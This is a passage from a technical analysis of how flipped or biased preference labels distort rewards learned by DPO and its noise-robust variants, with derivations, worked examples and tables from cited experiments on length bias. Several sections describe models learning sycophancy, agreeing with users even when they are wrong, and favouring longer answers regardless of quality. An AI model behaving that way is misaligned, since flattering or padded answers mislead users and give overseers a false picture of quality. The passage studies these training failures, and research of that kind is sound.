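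$$\frac{1}{s\,\beta\,(1-2e)}\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

where $s$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over all margins that the policy class can produce. The distance counts errors more heavily in directions where the training pairs differ more.

The factor $1-2e$ comes from the curvature of the loss. The correction makes the loss $1-2e$ times as curved around its minimum as DPO's loss on clean labels, before a final rescaling that does not move the minimum. The bound on the random error in the gradient stays the same, but an error of a given size moves the minimum further when the loss is flatter.

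This bound cannot hold for plain DPO on flipped labels, because it goes to zero as $n$ grows and plain DPO's bias does not. Chowdhury and colleagues obtain a bound for plain DPO by setting $e=0$, but it covers only clean labels. Citing the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate as evidence that plain DPO tolerates noise is therefore a misreading.

They go on to bound the loss in average true reward. To keep it below a chosen amount $g$, rDPO needs about

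$$n\ge\frac{\kappa\,d}{g^2s^2\beta^2(1-2e)^2}$$

pairs. The number $\kappa$ compares the largest variation in features that any policy in the class can produce with the smallest variation in the reference policy's responses. If the reference policy never varies some feature, the preference pairs contain no evidence about it and $\kappa$ is infinite.

Flips multiply the upper bound on the number of pairs needed by $1/(1-2e)^2$ compared with clean labels. By this measure, 20,000 pairs are equivalent to 7,200 clean ones at a flip rate of 20%, 3,200 at 30% and 800 at 40%. The actual increase can differ because this compares two upper bounds. The clean bound doesn't account for unflipped labels on clear-cut pairs being almost always right, so it misses the factor of 26 for a gap of 4.

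The bound is far too loose to guide how many pairs a project should collect. If margins can reach 4, $s$ is 0.018, compared with 0.25 at a margin of zero, which alone raises the required number of pairs 200-fold. Chowdhury and colleagues also expect $\kappa$ to grow with the number of features, $d$. This growth may be proportional, in which case $n$ grows with $d^2$. With 4,096 features, the width of Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, $d^2$ is about 17 million.

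For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that depends on how strongly the network's outputs curve as its parameters change. More data does not remove this term, and a higher flip rate makes it larger. The plain $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate therefore applies to log-linear policies. The theory also assumes that developers know the flip rate, which they rarely do.

### When flips are not independent

Both analyses assume that labels are flipped independently. Real mistakes often come in groups, for example when an annotator misreads the instructions and reverses the scale for a whole batch. Suppose three annotators each label a third of a dataset, and each has a 20% chance of reversing the scale throughout. The expected share of flipped labels is still 20%, as before, but there is about a 10% chance that at least two of the three reverse the scale, making most of the labels wrong. Recruiting more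 annotators would lower that probability, but collecting more labels from the same three would not.

The number of independent sources of error can matter more than the number of labels. A flip rate estimated for the whole dataset does not show whether errors are independent, but comparing annotators on the same pairs would.

Even when flips are independent, the guarantee Im and Li prove covers only how the implicit reward orders responses. A policy whose margins have shrunk can order every response correctly and still generate worse text.

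The two analyses also assume that a flip is equally likely in either direction. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* points out that human errors and biases can make preference noise asymmetric. Such systematic flips do not cancel out as the dataset grows, so more labels reduce the variance of the estimated margin but may leave it with the wrong sign.

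## Systematic flips and the direction in which they bias the reward

When annotators mistake length for quality, nearly all of their errors favour the longer response. A single flip rate can't capture this bias, so we need one rate for errors that favour the longer response and another for errors that favour the shorter one.

Number the two responses in every pair so that $y_1$ is the longer one. Let $e_0$ be the probability that the dataset records $y_1$ as the loser when the true preference is for $y_1$. Let $e_1$ be the probability that the dataset records $y_1$ as the winner when the true preference is for $y_2$. The recorded preference probability adds the labels for $y_1$ that survive to the labels for $y_2$ that flip:

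$$q=(1-e_0)p+e_1(1-p)$$

Qu and colleagues use the same formula. If $e_0=e_1$, it reduces to the formula for random flips.

### A bonus for being longer

The difference from random flips shows up in the lead of $y_1$, its share of the labels minus the share of $y_2$:

$$2q-1=(1-e_0-e_1)(2p-1)+(e_1-e_0)$$

Random flips only multiply the lead. Systematic flips also add a constant, which is positive if more errors favour the longer response. Close to zero, a lead is about half the corresponding margin, so for small gaps and small flip rates

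$$u\approx(1-e_0-e_1)D+2(e_1-e_0)$$

The first term is the familiar shrinkage. The second does not depend on $D$ and spuriously rewards $y_1$ for being longer.

Suppose $e_0=0$ and $e_1=0.3$, so annotators never wrongly reject the longer response, but 30% of the labels that should favour the shorter one flip. If the responses are equally good, 1,000 honest labels split 500 to 500. The flips move 150 of them, which makes the split 650 to 350 and the margin $\log(650/350)=0.62$. (The approximation gives 0.60.)

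A shorter response therefore has to be clearly better before DPO scores it higher. The margin is zero where $q=\tfrac12$, and solving for the true gap gives a reversal threshold of

$$\log\frac{1-2e_0}{1-2e_1}$$

At these rates, the threshold is $\log 2.5=0.92$. Annotators without this bias would have to choose the shorter response more than 71% of the time for it to win.

The table compares these flips with 15% random flips, which reverse the same number of labels on equally good pairs and also multiply the lead by 0.7. Both columns are calculations that assume unlimited labels and a margin that can be set freely for each pair.

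| True advantage of the longer response | Margin, $e_0=0$ and $e_1=0.3$ | Margin, 15% random flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.26 | −0.35 |
| −1 | −0.05 | −0.67 |
| −2 | −0.47 | −1.19 |
| −4 | −0.79 | −1.64 |

The random flips don't reverse any pair's margin, but the systematic flips reverse it in every pair where the shorter response is better by less than 0.92. They also inflate the margin when the longer response is better, and that margin has no upper limit. When the shorter response is better, its margin can never exceed $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, however good it is.

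The threshold also grows faster than the bonus. At $e_1=0.1$ the threshold is 0.22 and the bonus is 0.20, but at $e_1=0.4$ the threshold is 1.61 and the bonus is only 0.85. Once $e_1$ reaches 0.5, the threshold is infinite and the longer response wins every comparison.

Collecting more labels can make the majority more likely to be wrong. If the shorter response is better by 0.5, about 56% of the recorded labels favour the longer one, so the majority is wrong nearly nine times in ten with 100 labels and almost always with 1,000.

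### From pairs to a reward for length

DPO learns something close to a fixed bonus for an attribute that is either present or absent, such as a bulleted list. Length is judged relative to the other response, so its bonus can build up across comparisons.

Suppose three equally good responses have 100, 200 and 300 words, with the same flip rates as before. Each pair, considered alone, would give the longer response a margin of 0.62. The three margins can't all be 0.62, because the margin between the shortest and longest responses must equal the sum of the other two. If the dataset compares all pairs equally often, the best compromise is a margin of 0.42 between responses adjacent in length and 0.83 between the shortest and longest.

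If the dataset compares only neighbours, the fit requires no compromise, and the margins between neighbours add up. The extremes end up 1.24 apart, and in a chain of ten such responses the longest scores 5.6 above the shortest. Direct comparisons of those two would have supported a margin of only 0.62.

A network that learns something like a reward per word could extend the bonus to responses longer than any in the dataset. I expect this to depend heavily on the range of lengths in the data.

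### What the bonus does to the policy

At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 0.62 multiplies the policy's odds of producing the longer response by $(0.65/0.35)^{10}$, or about 490. If the reference model produces two equally good responses equally often, the trained policy produces the longer one 99.8% of the time. If the shorter response is better by 0.5, the policy still produces the longer one 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% under faithful labels.

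The effect on the whole output also depends on how common long responses were to begin with. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive that, under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the change in how often a policy shows an unwanted behaviour is proportional to the share of reference outputs with the behaviour times the share without it. They conclude that amplification practically disappears when the reference model almost never shows the behaviour.

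At $\beta=0.1$ that takes a lot of confidence. If all responses are equally good and 1% of the reference model's responses are long, a multiplier of 490 raises that share to 83%. It raises even a share of 0.01% to nearly 5%.

Lowering beta can offset the shrinkage that random flips cause on small gaps, but it also amplifies the bonus. A developer who lowers beta from 0.1 to 0.07 to correct for shrinkage by a factor of 0.7 raises the multiplier from 490 to about 6,900.

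These multipliers describe training that continues until the margins settle, and real runs are usually too short for that. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, for example, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2 3B at $\beta=0.1$ for one epoch on 20,000 pairs, which is about 625 updates with batches of 32. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, margins were still sharpening in the second epoch.

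The push towards length is also weak from the start. On equally good pairs, 65% of labels favor the longer response and 35% favor the shorter one, so the average push on a shared length margin is 0.15 at the first step, compared with 0.5 for an isolated pair. The push then fades as the margin approaches 0.62. With a small, constant step size, covering 90% of the distance to 0.62 takes more than three times as many steps as covering half of it.

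Because the odds depend exponentially on the margin, stopping early makes a large difference. The multiplier is 22 when the margin is halfway to 0.62, and only 1.9 when it is a tenth of the way. A smaller beta leaves training further from convergence, since each unit of margin requires a larger change in the policy. At $\beta=0.01$ the converged multiplier would be $e^{62}$, which a trained model should not be expected to approach.

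### When errors cancel and when they add up

Consider 20,000 pairs of equally good responses, of which 3,000 have flipped labels. If the flips are random, about 1,500 of them wrongly favour the longer response and 1,500 the shorter. The two counts typically differ by around 55, or 0.3% of the dataset. If annotators' preference for longer responses causes all the flips, all 3,000 favour the longer response, and the difference is 15% of the dataset.

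With a hundred times as many pairs, the chance difference grows only tenfold, to about 550, so its share of the dataset falls to 0.03%, while the systematic difference stays at 15%.

The same arithmetic applies to the gradient. Each flip shifts it by $\nabla_\theta u$, the direction in which that pair's margin grows fastest. Over many flipped pairs, the parts of these shifts that point in different directions cancel, while any part they share, such as one that makes longer responses more likely, accumulates.

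Labelling errors can be systematic with respect to one attribute of the answers but not another. Suppose half the users in a dataset support a new tax and half oppose it, and annotators tend to favour answers that agree with the user. The errors favour answers supporting the tax on half the prompts and answers opposing it on the other half, so any bonus for one side of the debate cancels. The bonus for agreeing with the user remains because every error contributes to it. Shapira and colleagues make this point about sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. They note that a dataset covering both sides of every issue can still teach a model that agreement is good.

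The cause of a labeling error matters less than its correlation with the text. For example, hurried annotators may click whichever response is on the left. If the interface shuffles the responses, these errors fall equally on long and short answers, and DPO only learns smaller margins. If the interface always puts the newer model's response on the left, DPO learns to reward the newer model's style.

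*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes changes in the rater's state as another source of correlated errors. The rater's state is not in the text, so a policy can't learn it directly. But the state biases the reward if it makes raters favour some kind of answer, such as an agreeable one. If it only makes them careless, it shrinks the reward margins.

The policy also has to be able to represent the attribute. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that a reward built from a written rubric has less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information missing from the rubric. A DPO policy has no comparable protection, because it is a complete language model whose probabilities can depend on almost any visible property of the text. Length is especially easy to represent, since the policy can lengthen its answers just by making the token that ends them less likely.

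If a policy class cannot represent the attribute, the bonus may go to a correlated one. For example, if the longer answers in a dataset are also more formal, a policy that could represent formality but not length would learn to write formally.

### A minority of flips can change what the reward measures

The flips so far depended only on which response was longer. Flips that depend on how two qualities trade off can do more damage.

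Suppose the true reward depends only on accuracy and every true preference is clear-cut, but annotators give length as much weight as accuracy. They choose the wrong response when its advantage in length exceeds its disadvantage in accuracy. If differences in accuracy and length are independent and their joint distribution is the same in every direction, annotators mislabel exactly a quarter of the pairs.

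The other 75% of the labels are correct, but a reward that weights accuracy and length equally fits all the labels perfectly, so DPO learns that reward. In feature space, it points 45 degrees away from the true reward. With unlimited data, flipping a random quarter of the labels on the same pairs instead would have left the learned reward pointing in the true direction.

Luo and colleagues use a general version of this construction to show the limits of their method, which starts from a DPO fit and then corrects the labels that don't match it. Here the wrong labels all match the fit, so the method stays near the wrong reward. In their simulations, DPO's average angle error was 0.591 when flips followed an irrelevant feature and 0.383 when they were random, although the features were also distributed differently in the two designs.

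The overall flip rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm. A dataset with 25% errors may support the correct reward or a quite different one, depending on how the errors are distributed.

### How a few strong preferences can outweigh a biased majority

Only mixed pairs, which compare a response that has an attribute with one that lacks it, can reveal the value of an attribute such as agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues study when the learned reward is higher, on average, for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. If the recorded preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, this happens exactly when the average log-odds that the agreeing response is preferred is positive over mixed pairs, with each response weighted by its probability under the reference model.

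Annotators can favour agreement on most pairs while the average log-odds favour correction, because one strong preference can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose one agreeing response is compared with ten correcting responses. Without flips, annotators would choose the agreeing response over nine of them 60% of the time and over the tenth, an excellent correction, 1% of the time. The average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response would be −0.09, slightly in favour of correcting the user.

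If 30% of the labels that favour a correction flip, the agreeing response wins 72% of the labels against each of the nine weaker corrections and 31% against the excellent one. Its average log-odds rises to +0.77. The excellent correction accounts for about 44% of the change, because its margin over the agreeing response falls from 4.60 to 0.81. The flips add a bonus for agreement and also cap the strong preferences for correction that used to offset it.

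This average predicts the policy's direction only when beta is large and the policy stays close to the reference. Suppose the reference model produces the agreeing response half the time and each correction 5% of the time. With the flipped labels, the policy agrees with the user 58% of the time at $\beta=2$ but only 0.3% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, because the excellent correction still has the highest reward and a small beta concentrates the policy on it. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that under strong optimisation, a few responses with extreme rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

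Preferences with systematic flips generally don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The example avoids this problem by comparing every correction with the same agreeing response and never with another correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement still gets a higher average reward if the positive average exceeds a bound that grows with the model's average error on mixed pairs. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and an exactly optimal policy, so it predicts the direction of training but not how far a given run will go.

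### Flips concentrated on hard pairs

Annotators can also make more errors on some pairs than on others without favouring either response. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give each pair its own flip rate $e$, which applies equally in both directions. They estimate it from six features, which are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards.

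None of these features changes when the two responses trade places, so the estimated rate can't favour the longer one. Length still matters in this model because long responses take more effort to compare, but the extra errors can favour either response.

The formula for random flips then applies to each pair with its own flip rate. A pair's margin therefore has the correct sign if its rate is below one half and the wrong sign if it is above, even when flips are rare in the dataset as a whole. If 10% of pairs have a flip rate of 60% and the rest have a rate of 5%, the average is only 10.5%, but DPO learns the wrong sign for every pair with the 60% rate.

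Even when all flip rates are below one half, uneven rates can distort comparisons that aren't in the dataset. Suppose accuracy and politeness are each worth one unit of reward per point. Some pairs differ only by one point of accuracy, which annotators find hard to judge, and 40% of those labels flip. Other pairs differ only by one point of politeness, and 10% of their labels flip. DPO learns a reward of 0.19 for the point of accuracy and 0.78 for the point of politeness.

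The reward difference has the right sign for every labelled pair. But a response with two extra points of accuracy now scores 0.38, while one with a single extra point of politeness scores 0.78. The errors did not favour either response in a pair, but they still biased the reward against accuracy because the policy can distinguish accuracy from politeness.

### The argument from swapping the responses

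Two papers claim that asymmetric noise needs no separate treatment in preference learning. Liang and colleagues argue in one sentence that it is equivalent to symmetric noise, since swapping the positions of the two responses reverses the correct label. Nishimori and colleagues state the idea as a lemma and prove it formally. The equivalence does not cover a bias towards long answers, because that bias adds a bonus for length to the reward, which symmetric noise could not do.

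In the lemma, each example consists of a first response, a second response and a label for the better one. Noise reverses the label with probability $a$ if the first response is truly better and with probability $b$ if the second is. Both rates are below one half and depend only on the true label. The score that the model gives a pair must change sign when the responses trade places, as any difference between two rewards does, including DPO's margin. Let $s$ be the share of examples in which the first response is truly better. The lemma's conclusion is that the expected loss is the same as under symmetric flips at the rate

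$$s\,a+(1-s)\,b$$

The proof starts from the fact that swapping the responses in an example and reversing its label leaves the loss unchanged, because the two sign changes cancel. Nishimori and colleagues then imagine tossing a coin for each pair and making both changes on heads. Afterwards the first response is truly better in half the examples, and noise reverses both kinds of label at the average rate above.

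The first step is correct. The second shows that the two error rates are equal on average over the whole dataset, but for the flips to be random, they must be equal within each pair. Whether they are equal within each pair depends on how the responses were assigned to their positions.

If the interface shuffles the responses, hurried annotators who click on the left have the same effect as random flips. Suppose 30% of the labels that should favour the right-hand response flip. The longer response wins a share $0.3+0.7p$ of the labels when it is on the left and $0.7p$ when it is on the right. The average is $0.15+0.7p$, which equals $q$ under 15% random flips. This holds for every pair, so the position bias only shrinks the margins.

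If flips depend on length, 650 of 1,000 labels on equally good pairs might favour the longer response. If we then swap the order of the responses in a random half of the pairs and reverse those labels to match, the first response wins 500 times, so the labels look balanced. But the longer response still wins 650 times. DPO computes its loss from the text and not from the position, so the margin still settles at 0.62. Symmetric flips at the lemma's average rate of 15% would have given a margin of zero.

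The lemma as stated fails if the dataset always lists the longer response first. In that case, the flip rates depend only on the label, both are below one half, and the margin changes sign when the responses are swapped, yet the two expected losses differ. The lemma must also assume that position is unrelated to what the responses contain, apart from which one is truly better.

Nishimori and colleagues illustrate the lemma with pairs of simulated numbers and show that random swapping leaves the loss unchanged, which confirms the first step of the proof. To test the equivalence itself, they would have to compare the loss with one computed from fresh symmetric noise at the average rate, on data in which position and content are related.

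The equivalence fails in their motivating example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. This corresponds to flip rates of 0 and 1, and a rate of 1 is outside the lemma's limit. Suppose GPT-4's response is truly better on 60% of the pairs. The formula then gives a symmetric flip rate of 40%, at which the labels would still reveal the better response. But the annotator always picks GPT-4, so the labels contain no information about quality.

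Nishimori and colleagues' guarantee for their own noise-robust losses relies on the lemma and needs the same extra assumption. Correcting DPO for the average flip rate does not help either, since a correction for 15% random flips would enlarge the bonus for length. Shuffling the responses before annotators see them is still worthwhile, because it turns a bias towards one side of the screen into random flips. It cannot do the same for a bias towards long answers, because moving an answer to the other side does not change its length.

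## Evidence on flips that depend on the content of the pair

A simulation can show whether flipped labels change the size of the learned reward or its direction, because the researcher knows the true reward. Luo and colleagues simulated rewards that are weighted sums of features, fitted the weights to flipped labels, and compared them with the true weights. They tested 12 settings, which combine 2,000 or 8,000 pairs, 10 or 50 features, and true reward gaps with a standard deviation of 1, 1.5 or 2.5. They ran each setting 100 times at each flip rate.

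They measured two errors. The angle error is the angle in radians between the fitted and true weights, and it alone determines how the reward ranks responses. The relative error is the distance between the fitted and true weights divided by the length of the true weights, so it also counts a wrong scale. If the fitted weights are $c$ times as long as the true ones and point $a$ radians away from them, then

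$$\text{relative error}=\sqrt{1+c^2-2c\cos a}$$

Rescaling the weights changes $c$ but not the angle $a$. When $a$ is below 90 degrees, the best scale is $c=\cos a$, which gives a relative error of $\sin a$, and only a smaller angle can reduce the error further.

### Scale and direction under random flips

The table shows averages over flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The first row is a baseline fitted to the same data with every flip undone. Luo and colleagues chose rDPO's assumed flip rate using clean validation pairs.

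| Fit | Relative error, random flips | Angle error, random flips | Relative error, feature-dependent flips | Angle error, feature-dependent flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unflipped labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |

Under random flips, DPO's errors correspond to weights with about 42% of their true length. rDPO's relative error of 0.406 is close to 0.374, the lowest possible at its angle, so it repairs nearly all of the scale and none of the direction. (Both calculations treat the averages as if they came from a single fit, so they are rough.)

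The angle error under random flips is mostly sampling error. The features in this design are Gaussian, so DPO would recover the right direction with unlimited data. On close pairs, a flip rate of $e$ multiplies the standard error by $1/(1-2e)$, which averages 2.6 over the four rates. This would raise the baseline angle of 0.150 to 0.39, close to the measured 0.383. If features vary equally in every direction, a reward with an angle error of $a$ radians misorders a share $a/\pi$ of new pairs, which is 5% for the baseline and 12% for DPO, though more labels would reduce the 12%.

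### When a feature determines which labels flip

In the feature-dependent design, Luo and colleagues made flips depend on a nuisance feature, which is unrelated to the true reward. Each extra standard deviation of this feature multiplies a pair's weight in the random selection of pairs to flip by $e^2$, or about 7. If the features are Gaussian and 20% of labels are flipped overall, roughly one pair in seven is more likely to be labeled wrongly than correctly.

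Even so, the flips don't change DPO's direction if the features are Gaussian, and Luo and colleagues found that all the methods then behaved as they did under random flips. The nuisance feature carries no information about which response is better. Among pairs where it is high, the correct label favours the first response as often as the second, so the reversed labels cancel. At any given true gap, the average flip rate is also the same as for random flips.

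The results in the table come from skewed features, which have many slightly negative values and a few large positive ones. Two weighted sums of such features can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, so the correct labels on high-nuisance pairs can lean to one side. Reversing them then pulls the reward in the opposite direction. This table shows the result at each flip rate:

| Flip rate | Angle error, DPO | Angle error, rDPO | Relative error, DPO | Relative error, rDPO | Lowest relative error at rDPO's angle |
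| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.277 | 0.278 | 0.407 | 0.296 | 0.274 |
| 20% | 0.424 | 0.427 | 0.602 | 0.456 | 0.414 |
| 30% | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.759 | 0.631 | 0.603 |
| 40% | 1.016 | 1.016 | 0.897 | 0.841 | 0.850 |

The last column is calculated from the average angles, so rDPO can fall slightly below it at 40%. rDPO again gets close to the best possible scale at every rate, but this helps less as the direction gets worse. At 40%, the learned weights point 58 degrees away from the true ones, and DPO's relative error is 0.897, compared with 1 for a reward with all its weights at zero. None of the other corrections that Luo and colleagues tried recovered the direction at this rate either.

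The design lacks a control with random flips on skewed features. Without flips, skewness barely changes the baseline angle, which is 0.153 compared with 0.150 for Gaussian features. But random flips can also change the direction when features are not symmetric, so part of the increase from 0.383 to 0.591 may come from skewness rather than the link between flips and the nuisance feature.

This kind of error also differs from annotator bias toward the nuisance feature, because it reverses the label whichever response the label favoured. Annotators who liked the feature would flip only the labels that went against it, which would add a bonus for the feature to the reward even if the features were Gaussian.

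In a third design, Luo and colleagues flipped labels only on clear-cut pairs, those with a true gap of at least 3.5. With 5 or 10% of all labels flipped, DPO's angle error was 0.150, nearly twice the 0.078 of the fit to unflipped labels. rDPO reduced it only to 0.147. With unlimited data, these flips would not change the fitted direction, because they depend only on the size of the true gap. But each flip contradicts a label that almost every honest annotator would have given, so its gradient on the weights is close to full size.

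Such flips are also the easiest to find. Luo and colleagues' proposed weighting method reduced the angle error to 0.092. As the minimum gap on flipped pairs rose from 1.5 to 4.5, the share of flips the method detected rose from 70% to 98%, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 83% to 94%.

### Flips that a language model can learn as a rule

Xu and colleagues injected content-dependent flips into language-model training. They start with a randomly initialised logistic model that computes a flip probability from the same six features of length, log-probability and implicit reward that their own method uses. They flip a label whenever the probability exceeds 0.8, and train the logistic model until the chosen share of pairs crosses that threshold. (Implicit rewards are all zero before DPO begins, so the two reward features matter only if they come from a policy that has already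 moved away from the reference.)

This design flips the label of every pair above the threshold and no others, so each pair's flip rate is either 0 or 1. At an overall rate of 20%, a fifth of the pairs, selected by their features, consistently train the policy toward the opposite of the true preference.

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B for one epoch on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, where the preferred and rejected responses come from different distributions and are easy to tell apart. They measured preference accuracy on clean test pairs. They measured win rate by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained policy's answers with those of the model before DPO.

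The columns headed "rule learned" give a calculated accuracy, $(1-e)A+e(1-A)$, where $A$ is the accuracy of the model trained without injected flips and $e$ is the share of pairs flipped. The calculation assumes that the model applies the flipping rule to the test pairs too and otherwise ranks them as accurately as the model trained without injected flips.

| Flipped share | HH_Golden accuracy | Rule learned | HH_Golden win rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | Rule learned | UltraFeedback win rate |
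| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 98.9% | – | 87.0% | 68.2% | – | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 53.6% | 64.4% |

The measured accuracies stay within 5 points of this prediction on both datasets. On HH_Golden, accuracy falls almost in step with the share of flipped labels. With random flips, it should stay high until the flip rate is close to one half, because there are 42,500 pairs and the responses are so easy to separate. Memorisation is an unlikely cause, since the test pairs are new and the model saw each training pair only once, so the model seems to have learned when to prefer the worse response.

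Results from Xu and colleagues' proposed method support this reading. In these runs, the method estimated flip probabilities from the two length features alone, yet reached 98.8% accuracy on HH_Golden with 40% of the labels flipped. Length alone therefore probably determined most of the flips, which would make the rule simple enough for DPO to learn.

Xu and colleagues did not test random flips at the same rates. The closest comparison is Luo and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which 30% random flips lowered accuracy by 1.4 points after two epochs. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 30% content-dependent flips lowered it by 12.8 points. The two experiments also differ in model, beta and number of epochs, so the type of flip may not explain the whole gap.

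The UltraFeedback baseline also differs from the flipped models in its training data. Xu and colleagues trained the 0% model on all 61,100 pairs, but before injecting flips they removed pairs whose two responses had similar scores, which left 42,400. The drop from 68.2% to 61.8% therefore reflects both the flips and the change in training data. Only comparisons between the flipped rows avoid this confound.

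Larger models also lost accuracy. When the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback fell from 73.9% to 65.0%, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 62.9% to 56.1%. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 62.1%, and its win rate from 45.8% to 35.4%. Xu and colleagues give no results without flips for either model, so the total loss is unknown.

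### Win rates that do not follow accuracy

A learned rule can't by itself explain the drop in win rate. On HH_Golden, the first 10% of flips lowered accuracy by about 5 points but win rate by 53. The policy must also have become worse on prompts that the rule doesn't cover, because losing every comparison on the tenth that it does cover would still have left the win rate at about 78%.

One possible cause is that flipped pairs produce the largest gradients when margins are large, and a model that separates the two kinds of response almost perfectly soon has large margins. Since the rejected responses in HH_Golden share a recognisable style, these gradients may add up to a general shift towards that style, though the experiment does not test this.

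On UltraFeedback, the win rate rises by 8 points as flips increase from 20% to 30%, while accuracy falls. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts, so chance variation from the prompts would typically be about 2 points. Variation between training runs could be larger, but the five runs behind each accuracy appear to be repeated samples of test pairs from one trained model. The judge's instructions also gave harmlessness the highest priority, so the win rate is a poor measure of general answer quality.

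### Reversals without a favoured side

The six features that Xu and colleagues use ignore the order of the responses, so the flip rate varies across pairs without a built-in preference for longer responses or any other kind.

Flipping labels according to the content of the pair may push the policy in one direction, depending on the correct labels. Suppose the rule selects pairs with large differences in length, and the longer response is truly better in 60% of them. After all of these labels are flipped, 60% of them favour the shorter response, so DPO trains the policy on those pairs to prefer shorter answers. This would show up in the lengths of the generated answers but not in accuracy or win rate.

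A test of directional errors would flip only the labels that favour one kind of response, such as the shorter one. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues ran such a test when training a language model. Nishimori and colleagues injected only random flips, both in their language-model runs and in a simpler test on images of digits. They leave noise that depends on content to future work, such as annotators being more likely to mislabel two similar responses.

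The useful comparison would have three arms: the original labels, those labels with some flipped at random, and those labels with some flipped to favour longer answers. The second and third arms would have the same number of flips, so any difference in answer length between them would come from the direction of the flips.

### Length bias in human and AI labels

Researchers can also study labels that already lean towards longer answers, such as the human labels in MultiPref. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that after DPO on this dataset, a model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's, and one with 8 billion parameters wrote answers 68 tokens longer.

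A longer answer is sometimes better, so not all of this growth is error. *BA-DPO* therefore also tests whether the implicit reward predicts the annotators' labels better on held-out pairs that differ in length than on pairs that do not. With DPO, it did so by 0.13 for the smaller model and 0.09 for the larger, which suggests that both had learned to use length as a cue. But the test uses labels from the same annotators, so it cannot show whether they were wrong to favour length.

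*BA-DPO* estimates the length bias as a single number while the policy trains. The estimate settled at 0.77–0.81 for the smaller model and 0.69–0.71 for the larger. Counting every win by the longer response as bias would have given 0.99, so the method attributes some of those wins to quality.

If these numbers are log-odds, as a constant added to the reward margin would be, they can be compared with the bonus that one-sided flips create. A bonus of 0.99 means that the longer of two equally good answers wins 73% of the time. On equally good pairs, annotators would create bonuses of 0.7 and 0.8 by reversing about 34% and 38% of the labels that should favour the shorter answer, and none of the others. These rates are somewhat higher than the 30% in the earlier example, which gave a bonus of 0.62.

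A method can curb the growth in length and still be biased about length. R-DPO, a variant that penalises length differences, eliminated 77–89% of the growth, more than *BA-DPO*'s own method did. But its advantage on pairs that differ in length became −0.04 for both models, because it had begun to prefer the shorter response. Group-DRO, which trains for the group of annotators on which the model performs worst, changed neither the length nor the advantage. *BA-DPO* argues that such a method relies on disagreement between annotators, which a bias they all share does not create.

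AI annotators can have the same bias. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO training on preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o with training on pairs where the larger model's response is always preferred. On prompts from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. The paper cites earlier work on language-model judges and treats GPT-4o's preference for long responses as the likely reason.

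Both models went through DPO, so any length growth that DPO causes regardless of the labels should largely cancel out in this comparison. However, the 200 characters are only a difference between two labellers. Always choosing the larger model's response mislabels pairs in that model's favour whenever the smaller model gave the better answer, and it also favours whatever response length is typical of the larger model. The total bias in GPT-4o's labels could therefore be larger or smaller than this difference.

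### Length growth that DPO adds

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) distinguishes two causes of long answers: a correlation between length and preference in the training data, and the way DPO optimises. Someone who measured only output length might blame the annotators for length that DPO's optimisation caused.

DPO sums log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, so long responses can produce larger changes in implicit reward. Suppose training makes every token in a 300-token response and a 100-token response 2% more probable than under the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, this raises the implicit reward of the longer response by 0.4 more than that of the shorter one, regardless of their quality.

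On the first training step, the push towards such a shift is proportional to the average length of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones, so it is zero when the averages are equal. Summing over tokens therefore amplifies a length difference in the labels but does not create one, at least at the start. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that annotators and reward models prefer longer responses even at equal quality, and argues that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity when preferred responses are systematically longer. However, the longer responses may really be better, and the gradient would then be the same.

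DPO could also lengthen answers in another way. Its loss constrains only the difference between the two log-probabilities, so both responses can become less likely while the margin grows. The lost probability then goes to text that no annotator compared, which may be longer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes this kind of drift to the loss being more sensitive to the rejected response's log-probability than to the preferred one's. That is incorrect as written, because a loss that depends only on the difference is equally sensitive to both. Each derivative has size $\beta\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the margin in favour of the recorded winner. The derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves do differ, and the less likely response has the larger one.

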